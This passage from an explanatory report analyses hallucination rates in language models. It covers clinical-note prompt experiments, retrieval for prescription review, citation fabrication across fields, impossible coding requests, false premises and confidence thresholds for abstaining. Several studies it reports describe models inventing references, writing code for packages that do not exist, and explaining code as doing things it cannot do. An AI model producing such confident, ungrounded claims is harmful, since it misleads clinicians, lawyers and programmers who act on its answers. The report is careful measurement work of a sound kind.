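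The 1.47% figure also combines results from good and bad prompts. One experiment gave the model a deliberately poor note to see whether it could repair it, and another consisted of notes that clinicians had written themselves. The figure does not describe any single system in the study, and a clinic could not expect that rate from any particular prompt.

Asgari and colleagues divided the hallucinations into four types:

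- **Fabrication (82 sentences).** The note contains something that nobody said.
- **Negation (56).** The note denies something that came up in the consultation, for example by recording "no chest pain" for a patient who complained of it.
- **Context (33).** The note mixes up topics that had nothing to do with each other.
- **Causality (20).** The note gives a cause for a condition when the doctor did not name one.

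Major hallucinations were most common in the plan, the part of a note that describes what colleagues and patients should do next. Asgari and colleagues found the negations most worrying, because a reader who did not hear the consultation can't tell which version is right.

### What changed from one prompt to the next

The table shows the experiments in which the team compared successive prompts. Each count covers 25 notes.

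| Experiment | Method | Hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Structured prompt | 4 major, 5 minor | 24 | 114 |
| 8 | Structured prompt, revised | 1 major, some minor | 10 | 74 |
| 5 | Facts extracted before writing | 25 major, 29 minor | 47 | 188 |
| 6 | Output in fixed fields | 4 in total | 61 | 130 |
| 11 | Output in fixed fields, revised | 2 major, 1 minor | 0 | 54 |

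Asgari and colleagues report a 75% reduction in major hallucinations, from 4 in Experiment 3 to 1 in Experiment 8. These counts are too small to establish that the new prompt was better.

If the two prompts were equally likely to cause a major hallucination, each of the five errors would be like a coin toss, as likely to occur under one prompt as the other. Five coin tosses have 32 possible sequences, and 12 of them split 4 to 1 or 5 to 0. So even if the revision had no effect, there would be a 37.5% chance of a difference at least this large in either direction. The 95% confidence interval for the revision's effect is wide, ranging from eliminating almost all major hallucinations to causing two and a half times as many.

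The same calculation gives very different answers for the other comparisons:

| Comparison | Counts | Chance of a split at least this uneven if nothing had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments 3 and 8, major hallucinations | 4 and 1 | 38% |
| Experiments 3 and 8, major omissions | 24 and 10 | 2% |
| Experiments 3 and 5, major hallucinations | 4 and 25 | 0.01% |
| Experiments 6 and 11, all hallucinations | 4 and 3 | 100% |
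| Experiments 6 and 11, major omissions | 61 and 0 | practically zero |

The calculation treats errors as independent, but several may come from one badly written note, so the true chances are somewhat higher. The evidence is still fairly strong that better prompts reduced omissions and that extracting facts first did harm. The experiments provide hardly any evidence that rewording the prompt reduced hallucinations.

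The team would have needed about 100 notes under each prompt to detect a real fall from 4 errors to 1 per 25 notes with reasonable confidence. Checking that many takes a lot of doctors' time, since two of them have to compare every note with its transcript. In general, the fewer errors a prompt produces, the more notes someone has to read to find out whether a new version produces fewer.

The team also chose Experiments 8 and 11 as its two best after refining the prompts on the same 25 consultations, so part of these experiments' advantage may be luck.

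It is also unclear which change would account for any improvement. Asgari and colleagues aimed to change one thing at a time, but the prompts in Experiments 3 and 8 differ in many ways. The later prompt has a new template, asks for important negative findings such as the absence of fever, requires drugs to be listed in a fixed format, and allows the status "unknown" for a medical problem. It also drops a sentence telling the model that every decision is "life or death". Both prompts forbid adding anything that the transcript does not mention, so that rule can't explain any difference in their results.

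One new instruction, to always record whether the patient has drug allergies, could cause hallucinations. If nobody mentioned allergies in the consultation, a model that follows the instruction too literally may write "no known allergies". The prompt does include a safe alternative, which is to write "not mentioned" where the transcript lacks information.

### Grading the harm

A count of major errors still gives a delayed blood test and a fatal overdose the same weight. Allaf and Ozcan (2026) raise the same objection to plain hallucination rates in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, a study of orthodontic advice. They point out that an invented citation and an invented treatment protocol would lead a clinician to do very different things.

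Asgari and colleagues therefore gave major errors a second grade, following the approach that regulators use for medical devices. It combines two estimates:

1. **Likelihood.** Five bands run from "very low", for errors in under 1% of cases, to "very high", for errors in over 90%.
2. **Consequence.** Five levels run from "minor", such as a slight injury from which one patient soon recovers, to "catastrophic", such as the deaths of several patients. The death of one patient counts as "major", so the word has a different meaning here from its meaning in the first grading.

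Suppose one note in 25 contains an invented instruction to stop a blood thinner. The likelihood is 4%, which falls in the "low" band, but the error could kill a patient. The team would rate this as a greater risk than an equally frequent error that at worst inconveniences a patient.

A sample of 25 notes is too small for the lowest band. One error is already a rate of 4%, and a prompt that produced no errors could still have a true rate of 11%, as with the 25 résumés. It would take a much larger test to show that a dangerous error occurs in fewer than 1% of notes.

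### Comparison with notes by clinicians

Asgari and colleagues claim that their best prompts produced fewer errors than human note-takers. Their figures for humans come from an earlier study by Moramarco and others, which found an average of 1 error and 4 omissions per note. The notes in Experiment 11 averaged 0.12 hallucinations and 2.2 omissions.

That comparison is weak because different reviewers judged the notes in the two studies. Asgari's team also made a direct comparison. Clinicians wrote notes from transcripts, and the reviewers checked them in the same way as the model's. The clinicians' notes contained slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions. This result is more mixed than the headline claim, because a missing symptom can be as dangerous as an invented one.

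All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, a company whose product had used the prompts from the first two experiments. They published their prompts and used publicly available transcripts, so others can repeat the work. But an independent repeat would also need real consultations, which are often less orderly than mock ones.

### Adding facts to the prompt

Supplying information has reduced hallucination more clearly than rewording the prompt. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* describes a system that checks prescriptions for problems. The researchers ran it twice on the same 213 prescriptions, once with the model's own knowledge and once with drug information added.

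With the added information, the number of prescriptions that received a hallucinated comment fell from 42 (19.7%) to 10 (4.7%). These comments included wrong dosing advice and drug interactions that the package insert does not mention.

The researchers compared the two runs with McNemar's test. On 33 prescriptions the model hallucinated only without the information, and on one it hallucinated only with it. A split this uneven would be extremely unlikely if the information made no difference.

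The system made nearly as many comments with the information (94) as without it (101), so the drop in hallucinations did not come from saying less. The number of comments that were not hallucinations rose from 59 to 84. Eight of the ten remaining hallucinations concerned drug interactions, mostly in prescriptions for more than two drugs. The researchers suggest that the model still goes beyond the supplied text when information about several drugs overlaps.

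Added information helps less when it doesn't contain the answer. *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* tested how models interpret medical images with and without a description of the patient's clinical situation. The description lowered the share of answers with invented findings from 81% (1,026 of 1,260) to 67% (849 of 1,260). The reason for a scan can help a model guess what the scan might show, but the model still has to interpret the image.

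The choice of model made a bigger difference than the description. Across both conditions, Gemini 2.0 hallucinated in 52% of its assessments and Perplexity AI in 83%, a gap of 31 percentage points, compared with 14 from adding the description.

### Is the prompt or the model at fault?

Anh-Hoang, Tran and Nguyen (2025), in *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models*, propose two measures to separate the influence of the prompt from that of the model:

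prompt sensitivity = average, over prompts, of | hallucination rate with that prompt − the model's mean rate |

model variability = average, over models, of | hallucination rate of that model − the prompt's mean rate |

The vertical bars mark absolute values, so only the size of each difference counts. The results with invented medical details give a small worked example.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Model variability |
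|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 53% | 65% | 0.06 |
| With the warning | 23% | 7.67% | 0.08 |
| **Prompt sensitivity** | 0.15 | 0.29 | |

GPT-4o's two rates, 53% and 23%, are each 15 percentage points from their mean of 38%, so its prompt sensitivity is 0.15. In this example, changing the prompt affects the rate more than changing the model does. High sensitivity can help or hurt an operator. GPT-5 is more sensitive than GPT-4o, and it has both the worst and the best rates in the table.

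Anh-Hoang and colleagues applied the measures to five open models, including Llama 2, Mistral 7B and DeepSeek 67B. They used five types of prompt: a plain question, a question with solved examples, a question with an instruction to be factual, a request to reason step by step, and a vague or misleading question. They attributed a model's hallucinations mainly to the prompt if the model had high sensitivity and low variability, as Llama 2 did, and mainly to the model itself if it had low sensitivity and high variability, as DeepSeek did.

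The classification has several problems. The formula defines model variability for each prompt, across all the models, yet the paper gives each model its own value. The boundary between "high" and "low" is the median of the five models tested, so adding a sixth can change a model's category. Mistral 7B was below both medians and should have been "unclassified" under the paper's own rules, but the paper lists it as having mixed causes.

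Even with better data, a hallucination that disappears when someone rewords the question does not prove that the wording was at fault. For example, a doctor who misread a laboratory report might ask about serum neurostatin. A warning in the prompt would help the model answer, but a more reliable model would flag the term without one.

Across the five models, Anh-Hoang and colleagues report hallucination rates of 38.3% for vague prompts and 18.1% for step-by-step prompts. This difference may overstate the benefit of careful prompting, because their example of a vague prompt asks about "the Swiss capital, which I think is Geneva", which is false as well as loosely worded. A fairer comparison would be with an ordinary question. The average over all prompts and models was about 27%, so if the five prompt types had equal weight, the other three averaged about 26%. Against those three, step-by-step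 prompts would have lowered the rate by about 8 percentage points instead of 20.

Even these figures may be unreliable because the paper contradicts itself. It presents results for GPT-4 but lists not evaluating GPT-4 as a limitation. Llama 2's rate on TruthfulQA is 27.8% in one table and 31.2% in another. One passage says that step-by-step prompts significantly reduced hallucination, while another explains why the type of prompt made little difference.

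### Prompts that increase errors

Anh-Hoang and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning could also backfire. When a model lacked the necessary knowledge, asking it to reason sometimes produced a longer answer that was still wrong but came with a detailed justification. This fits the rise in wrong names that Dhuliawala's team found with Llama 2. Reasoning can help a model recall stored facts, but when the facts are missing, each extra step is another chance to make something up.

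Asgari's fifth experiment shows that the same thing can happen when the source contains all the facts. The model first had to break the transcript into short, separate facts, and then write the note from them. This produced 25 major hallucinations, compared with 4 in Experiment 3. Major omissions nearly doubled, and the team considered the results too poor for a safety assessment to be worthwhile.

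Asgari and colleagues did not establish the cause, but splitting a conversation into a list can lose information. For example, a patient might say that her mother had asthma and that she gets breathless on stairs. If the list contains only "asthma" and "breathless on stairs", the second step could wrongly record that the patient has asthma. If the first step leaves out a symptom, a model that works only from the list can't restore it.

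More structure did not reliably help either. In Experiment 16, the team tried a new way of producing notes from templates and found more major hallucinations and more minor omissions than in Experiment 8. But Experiment 11, which used fixed fields, had no major omissions. A team therefore has to test each new structure on its own task.

The effect of asking for brevity is also hard to predict. A short answer makes fewer claims, so it has fewer chances to be wrong. But it takes more words to dispute a false premise than to accept it. A model with room for one sentence may interpret the cardiac spiral sign instead of explaining that no such sign exists. In a clinical note, brevity can also reduce hallucinations but cause omissions.

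Asgari's experiments do not show how asking for concise answers affects hallucination, because the prompts in Experiments 3 and 8 both told the model to be extremely concise. The prompt in Experiment 8 also told it to be "highly detailed", which encourages longer answers. In the experiment with invented details, shorter cases led to slightly higher odds of hallucination than longer ones with the same medical content, but that experiment varied the length of the question, not the answer. To isolate the effect, a tester would have to send the same requests with and without a length limit and count both errors and omissions in the answers.

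## Why do the same remedies leave different error rates in different domains?

Error rates differ between domains before anyone applies a remedy. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models without access to a search engine for research papers on 101 topics in four fields. A program looked up their 69,557 references in three scholarly databases and counted a reference as hallucinated if it found no close match.

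| Field | Hallucinated references |
|---|---|
| Language processing and AI | 26.6% |
| Biomedicine | 39.4% |
| Climate and environmental science | 41.8% |
| Structural engineering | 50.1% |

To compare the field with other influences, Naser used Cramér's V. It measures how closely two sets of categories are related, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (one fully determines the other). When the outcome has only two values, here real or hallucinated, the formula is

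V = √(χ² / *n*)

where *n* is the number of references. χ² (chi-squared) grows as the observed counts move away from the counts to expect if the influence made no difference. For the field, χ² was 2,603.5, so V = √(2,603.5 / 69,557), or 0.193. The choice of model had a V of 0.236. The framing of the prompt, meaning whether it asked for recent advances or for the most influential papers, had a V of 0.115.

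The field therefore mattered more than the framing but less than the model, though none of these effects is large. With two outcomes, V² is the share of the variance explained, which is about 4% for the field. Knowing the field helps little in judging a single reference, but it matters to a publisher who receives thousands.

The percentages are upper limits because the matching was strict. About 58% of the "hallucinated" references were near matches, and another model searched the web for 75 of these and found that 71 were real papers. Counting all near matches as real would lower the overall rate from 41.7% to 17.4%. Naser doesn't give the lower rate for each field, so part of the gap between fields may come from slightly garbled references to real papers.

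The rates by framing were 74.1% for recent work and 55.0% for influential work. Both are higher than the overall rate of 41.7%, so they must leave out some of the references. Some prompts in the study supplied a list of papers to choose from, and excluding those prompts would account for the difference. If so, the rates by field mix recall with choosing from a list, and the rates for recall alone would be higher.

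No model gave any references in 3,030 answers to prompts that told it not to cite papers. Naser also concludes from this that prompts cause models to invent references, but the result mainly shows that the models followed the instruction.

### What an equal cut would leave

A one-line warning reduced invented details in patient cases by about one third. If a remedy reduced errors by one third in every field, the error rate would fall from 26.6% to 17.7% in language processing and AI, and from 50.1% to 33.4% in structural engineering. A list of 30 references would still contain about 5 bad ones in the first field and 10 in the second. The rate in structural engineering would remain above the original rate in language processing and AI, and reaching 17.7% would require a cut of about 65%.

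Few studies test the same remedy in several domains, so it is an assumption that a remedy reduces errors equally in each. The effect of Chen's fine-tuning on drug names carried over to other subjects, but only for one kind of false premise.

### Search, reasoning and model size in four domains

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) provides a broader comparison, using 950 opening questions about law, research, medicine and coding. A second model continues each conversation with two follow-up questions. In the first three domains, the tested model must cite a source for every factual claim. A judge model searches for the source, reads it, and counts the claim as hallucinated if the source doesn't exist or doesn't fully support it. In coding, the judge looks for packages, functions and arguments that don't exist.

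| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 77.3% | 96.9% | 95.3% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5 | 52.8% | 91.1% | 92.8% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.4% | 79.4% | 72.7% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% |

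The coding figures are shares of responses, while the others are shares of claims, so they are not directly comparable. The claim figures also count true statements with the wrong source, so an 84% rate in research does not mean that 84% of Opus's claims were false.

The changes within each column are easier to interpret. The next table gives them relative to the starting rate.

| Change | Law | Research | Medicine | Coding |
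|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model (GPT-5-nano to GPT-5) | −32% | −6% | −3% | −29% |
| Reasoning (GPT-5.2) | −28% | −5% | +2% | −13% |
| Search (GPT-5.2 with reasoning) | +6% | −30% | −34% | −51% |
| Search (Opus 4.5) | −26% | −65% | −66% | +13% |

The effect of each change varied across the four domains. A larger model and reasoning helped mostly in law and coding, whereas search greatly reduced errors in research and medicine. Error rates rose with search in two cases, but both increases are small enough to be due to chance. One was a rise of 3.3 percentage points for Opus in coding, over 600 responses.

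Search is the closest of these changes to prompt refinement, because it adds text to what the model reads. Fan and colleagues did not test rewording or adversarial training, so the table can't show how much the effects of either would differ across domains.

More reasoning did not steadily reduce errors. On the law questions, GPT-5.2's error rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% with a little, 33.5% with a medium amount and 25.7% with the most. Opus's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting. Models that reasoned more also wrote longer answers with more references, which gave them more chances to make mistakes.

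In law, research and medicine, errors also became more common in later turns of a conversation, partly because models repeated their own mistakes. In the research conversations, between 4% and 20% of the wrong references from the first turn came back later, depending on the model. In coding, errors became less common in later turns. Coding conversations tend to start with a broad request to build something and then narrow to fixing one function, which gives the model fewer chances to make things up.

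### Coding requests that nobody could satisfy

Error rates can differ even more within one domain. For *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) wrote 270 coding requests that are impossible to satisfy. Some were for an algorithm that would violate a theorem, and others for a software package that does not exist. They sent these and 91 similar but solvable requests to 17 open-weight models. The models produced ungrounded code for 54% of the impossible requests and refused 31%. In 1,547 responses to the solvable requests, they refused only once.

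Differences between requests explained 34% of the variance in outcomes, while differences between models explained 15%. The requests asked for different things, such as a fictional package or an impossible sorting method, so the 34% does not measure the effect of wording. About 6% would arise by chance with this many requests and models. Thirty-three of the requests fooled at least 16 of the 17 models, and ten fooled none.

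Much depended on the software ecosystem, meaning the language and the registry where its programmers publish packages.

| Nonexistent item | All 17 models | Five largest models |
|---|---|---|
| JavaScript package (npm) | 94% | 87% |
| Rust package | 87% | 84% |
| C header file | 76% | 68% |
| Go module | 63% | 50% |
| Python package (PyPI) | 63% | 50% |
| Java library | 33% | 15% |

Each row covers 20 requests or fewer, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between JavaScript and Java is very wide. The improvement from larger models also varied by type of request. On theoretical impossibilities, the rate fell from 84% in the smallest group of models to 32% in the largest, but on plausible things that do not exist, it fell only from 88% to 61%.

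Models hallucinated on 64% of requests for an example to use in internal documentation, compared with 43% of requests from someone who said they were learning the language, a difference of about 21 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 34). Each request appeared in only one framing, so the documentation requests may simply have been harder, although the framings kept the same order by hallucination rate after Dasu and colleagues allowed for the type of request. An experiment that put every request into every framing would settle whether the framing caused the difference.

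### Rates for the newest models

The models in these studies are older or smaller than the best available in late 2026. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, runs a benchmark that includes newer ones. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes its 6,000 questions on business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. The benchmark's main score runs from −100 to 100. Correct answers raise it, wrong answers lower it, and abstentions have no effect.

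The best score in the original *AA-Omniscience* paper was 4.8. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Artificial Analysis' leaderboard for the benchmark with 44, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 43. Fable 5.1 answered 67% of the questions correctly. If the score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which fits its description, Fable 5.1 answered about 24% of the questions incorrectly and gave no full answer to the other 9%.

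No model led in every domain in the first round of tests. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) ranked Claude 4.1 Opus first in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 first in business, and Grok 4 first in health and science. The current leaderboard shows domain scores as colours, scaled separately within each domain, so readers can compare models on health questions but can't tell whether health is harder than law.

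Fan and colleagues used models from 2025, so their percentages are probably too high for today's best models. The differences between domains may have changed too.

### How well the training data cover the subject

Naser suggests that models invent fewer references in fields that their training data cover well. Researchers in language processing and AI publish much of their work in free preprints and conference papers, whereas structural engineers mainly use subscription journals. This explanation fits the order of the four fields' error rates, but Naser did not measure how much of each field's literature the training data contained.

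Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, looked for the same effect within mental health. In June 2025, they had GPT-4o write two literature reviews on each of three disorders, from the most to the least studied. One review was general and the other specialised in digital treatments. They then searched by hand for all 176 references in the reviews.

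| Disorder | Fabricated, general review | Fabricated, specialised review | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder | 1 of 35 (3%) | 3 of 33 (9%) | 6% |
| Binge eating disorder | 6 of 36 (17%) | 11 of 24 (46%) | 28% |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 10 of 31 (32%) | 4 of 17 (24%) | 29% |

The model invented references almost five times as often for the two less familiar disorders as for depression. A more specific prompt had a less consistent effect, which was statistically significant only for binge eating disorder. For body dysmorphic disorder, the specialised review had the lower rate. Each cell of the table comes from only one review, so one unusual output could change the whole cell.

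The spread within mental health, from 6% to 29%, is about as wide as that between Naser's four fields, so "medicine" is too broad a category for predicting an error rate. In neurocritical care, a small specialty that treats life-threatening conditions of the nervous system, *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* reports that 27% of GPT's references and 50% of Grok's were fabricated. Error rates also vary between programming languages. In Fan and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 hallucinated in 29% of its responses about Python, which is very widely used, and in 62% of those about Elixir, which is much less common.

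Other results don't fit this explanation. JavaScript is also very widely used, yet models accepted nonexistent JavaScript packages as real more often than nonexistent packages for any other language. Perhaps npm lists so many small packages that an unfamiliar name looks normal. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, checked 800 answers from real conversations in 2023 and found hallucinations in 31.4% of them. The rate was 60% for mathematics, 60% for dates and calendars, and 42% for AI and machine learning.

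Training data contain plenty of arithmetic and calendars, but questions about them often require a calculation that a model can get wrong however many examples it has seen. The high rate for AI is harder to reconcile with the low rate in Naser's audit. The difference may come from small samples, since the 400 conversations covered 24 topics, or from a broader definition of hallucination. About a third of the errors that Ren and colleagues counted were answers that conflicted with the user's request, such as a description of a drug when the user had asked how to make it.

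Fan and colleagues also asked 350 short questions about the arts, geography, history, research and science, and saw no clear difference between domains. Whether the subject was obscure or invented mattered more. Models often declined to answer about invented artworks and papers but guessed about real ones that few people know. The researchers suggest that a model's training data usually contains some trace of an obscure item, so a guess has a chance of being right.

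Thin coverage of a field in the training data also limits how well the remedies can work. A reworded prompt has fewer stored facts to draw out, and adversarial training is more likely to teach the model new facts that displace old ones.

### Whether the model has a source

In medicine, only 1.47% of the sentences in Asgari's notes lacked support in the transcript, whereas Omar's models accepted invented details in 66% of cases, with no source to check them against. The tasks differ in other ways too, and one figure counts sentences while the other counts answers. Still, such a large gap within one domain suggests that the task matters more than the subject.

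Search also narrowed the differences between domains for Opus 4.5. Its error rates in law, research and medicine ranged from 45% to 86% without search and from 29% to 33% with it. This suggests that most of the difference between these domains came from how much the model had to recall. The same may not be true of other models, since GPT-5.2 with search still ranged from 36% in law to 53% in research.

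One reason may be the kind of source each model finds. Fan and colleagues distinguished two kinds of error: references that did not exist or had wrong details, and claims that the cited source did not support. The figures below are for research questions.

| Model | Faulty reference | Unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| The same, with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
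| Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| The same, with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Search nearly eliminated faulty references for both models. It helped GPT-5.2 much less with the content, probably because GPT-5.2 more often cited research papers, while Opus relied more on encyclopedias. Many of the papers were PDF files that the models could not open from a link, so they had to guess what the papers contained.

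Legal research companies have presented retrieval as a solution to hallucination. According to Stanford HAI, a Stanford University research institute, some promised "hallucination-free" legal citations without hard evidence or a precise definition of the term. Its researchers tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that look up legal documents before answering, and found hallucinations in at least one of every six queries. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) later published the test in a peer-reviewed journal.

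A model answering a legal question may find a relevant court decision that has since been overturned or that applies only in another state. It can then quote the decision accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion. When a model summarizes a consultation, by contrast, the transcript contains nearly everything it needs.

### How easily somebody can check the answer

A program can check whether a software package exists by looking it up in a registry. Checking a claim about a research paper takes much longer. When Fan and colleagues had two postgraduates check about 120 claims from ten answers, the work took around ten hours, because the students first had to understand the papers.

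Easy checking can remove many errors before they reach the user, but it does not stop a model from making them. Even Opus 4.5, the best model in coding without search, hallucinated in about a quarter of its responses. Easy checking also makes adversarial training cheaper, since a program can identify wrong responses, whereas in medicine the trainers may need a doctor.

Automatic checks have limits even in coding. Dasu and colleagues found that 47% of the hallucinated responses installed, imported or called something that does not exist, so a computer would report an error. Another 43% used only real code, but the comments or explanation claimed that the code did something it could not do. Such a program may run without errors, so somebody has to compare the claims with the code to find the mistake.

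References are easier to check than most statements, partly because invented ones tend to change when the prompt is repeated. When Naser gave a model the same prompt three times, 88.9% of the references that appeared at least twice were real, compared with 28.6% of those that appeared once. Keeping only the repeated references requires no database, but it discards real ones that appear only once.

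### How often users bring false premises

Users in some domains may be more likely to ask about things that do not exist. A patient might misremember the name of a drug, and a programmer might ask for a package that another chatbot invented. The rate for a domain then depends on the mix of requests:

overall rate = (1 − *f*) × rate on sound requests + *f* × rate on requests with a false premise

Here *f* is the share of requests with a false premise. The models that Dasu and colleagues tested hallucinated on 5% of the solvable requests and 54% of the impossible ones. The table applies those rates to two invented domains. The last column assumes a remedy that halves the 54% rate and leaves the 5% rate unchanged.

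| Requests with a false premise | Overall rate before | Overall rate after |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6.0% | 5.4% |
| 20% | 14.8% | 9.4% |

The remedy works equally well on false premises in both domains, but it removes 9% of all hallucinations in the first and 36% in the second. A warning about false details or fine-tuning on trick questions could therefore help a lot in one application and very little in another.

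The error rate on false premises also varies with what the user asks for. Fan and colleagues found that models often declined to answer a question about an invented paper, while Dasu and colleagues found that models usually wrote code for an invented package. The studies used different models, but the task may also matter. "I don't know" is a natural answer to a question about an unknown item, whereas a request to use the item implies that it exists.

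More capable models do not necessarily cope better with false information. *PHRBENCH* (2026) tested 18 models on chemistry, biomedicine, physics and coding questions, with either true or false background information. False information lowered accuracy by 7.7 percentage points on average. GPT-5.2 lost 16.9 points, from 61.6% to 44.7%, while the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B lost only 1.7, though it started at 31.2%.

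These experiments set the share of requests with false premises in advance, so they can't show how common such requests are in medicine, law or programming. An operator can estimate the share for a particular application by having someone who knows the subject read a random sample of its requests.

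## How is an acceptable error rate set for an application?

Some errors usually remain after adversarial training or prompt refinement, so the people responsible for an application have to set an acceptable error rate, which is the highest rate they will allow for each severity of error. This rate depends on how people use the output, so the same model can be good enough for one job and unsafe for another.

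### From an error to a limit

Setting an acceptable error rate starts with choosing the unit of failure. For a model that writes notes of clinic consultations, the unit could be a faulty sentence, answer or note, or a wrong decision about treatment. The choice matters because small error rates add up in a long document. If a model invents 1% of its citations and the errors are independent, about 45% of legal briefs with 60 citations will contain at least one invented citation. To keep that share below 1%, the model could invent no more than about one citation in 6,000. The most useful unit is usually whatever somebody acts on as a whole, such as a clinical note or a legal brief.

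The clinic then lists the people an error could harm. A patient could receive the wrong drug, a nurse could spend an hour tracking down a test nobody ordered, and the doctor who signed the note could face a complaint. The patient belongs on the list even though she may never see the note.

Next, the clinic grades errors by what could happen if a reader acted on them, as Asgari's team did for clinical notes. The harm also depends on whether anyone catches the error first. For each grade,

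harm rate = error rate × share of errors that go unnoticed × share of unnoticed errors that cause harm

Suppose 1 note in 200 contains a severe error, the doctor who checks the notes misses 20% of these errors, and one in ten missed errors harms a patient. Severe errors would then harm about one patient per 10,000 notes. If the clinic wants no more than one per 50,000, it has to limit severe errors to 1 note in 1,000.

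The share of errors that goes unnoticed is hard to estimate. The clinic could plant known errors in some notes and count how many the doctors find, but doctors who know about the test will probably read more carefully than usual. Some errors, such as a false "no chest pain", are also much harder to spot than others, such as a prescription for 5,000 tablets.

The clinic should also compare the model's notes with those its doctors write now. If 1 in 500 of the doctors' notes contains a severe error, a limit of 1 in 100 for the model would probably make patients worse off. The comparison has to include omissions, since the clinicians in Asgari's study invented slightly more than the model but left out less. Even if the error rates are equal, the risks may differ, because a model's weakness can affect patients at every clinic that uses it rather than just one doctor's patients.

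The clinic might end up with limits like these invented ones:

| Grade | Example | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | "No known allergies" for a patient who is allergic to penicillin | 1 note in 1,000 |
| Moderate | A follow-up blood test that nobody ordered | 1 note in 100 |
| Minor | The wrong day for the start of a cold | 1 note in 10 |

It also needs limits on omissions and a minimum coverage, so that a system cannot meet the other limits by declining every difficult consultation. Testing the limit on severe errors takes a lot of review. Even if reviewers find no severe errors, they must read about 3,000 notes to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000.

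### How sure should a model be before it answers?

A similar choice arises for each individual answer. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold, *t*, in the instructions, along with a scoring rule. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is

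*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Answering pays only if this is above zero, the score for abstaining. Multiplying by (1 − *t*) gives the condition

*p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*

The −*pt* on both sides cancels, leaving *p* > *t*, so the model should answer only when its chance of being right is greater than the threshold. The table applies this rule to a question the model has an 80% chance of answering correctly.

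| Threshold *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1.0 | Abstain |

The 2025 preprint lists the penalty for *t* = 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3, the figure in the later *Nature* version. Other versions of the rule use different points but have the same threshold. In the experiments for *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues awarded 1 point for a right answer, *t* for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) awards 1 − *t* for a right answer and deducts *t* for a wrong one, so at *t* = 0.85 a right answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85.

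An operator can also work out the threshold from the harm of a wrong answer. If a wrong answer does *L* times as much harm as a right answer does good, the threshold is *L*/(1 + *L*).

A brainstorming aid might suggest companies that could supply a part. A good suggestion could save days, while a bad one wastes only the time of a quick search. If a bad suggestion does a tenth as much harm as a good one does good, the aid should offer any suggestion whose probability of being good is above 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. Most suggestions near that threshold will be wrong, so the aid should present them as leads to check. A threshold of 0.5 would suppress many useful suggestions.

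A tool that recommends drug doses needs a much higher threshold, because a wrong answer could kill a patient while a right one saves a pharmacist a minute. If a wrong answer is 1,000 times as bad as a right one is good, the threshold is 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%. Even the table's threshold of 0.9 would let the tool recommend a dose with nearly a 10% chance of being wrong.

The threshold also limits the error rate. If the model is calibrated and follows the rule, at most a share 1 − *t* of its answers will be wrong. The actual share will usually be lower, because the model's confidence will be well above the threshold on many questions.

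The rule gives no penalty for abstaining, but abstaining is sometimes harmful. If it loses *d* points, the threshold falls to (*L* − *d*)/(1 + *L*). With *L* = 9 and *d* = 1, the threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.8. A dosing tool for an ambulance crew that can't reach a pharmacist might therefore need a lower threshold than the same tool in a hospital.

In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues say that penalties would ideally reflect real-world harm, but that this is impractical for a general test because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. In the *Nature* version, they note that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less damage than inventing the capacity of a lift. The people who run a single application know much more about its users and the likely harm, so they are better placed to choose a penalty.

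### Do models obey a stated threshold?

For the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues gave four models the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, with and without the scoring rule in the prompt. The scores below subtract one point for each wrong answer.

| Model | Rule not stated | Rule stated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

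All four models scored higher when the prompt stated the rule, and they abstained more as the threshold rose. But they did not abstain enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

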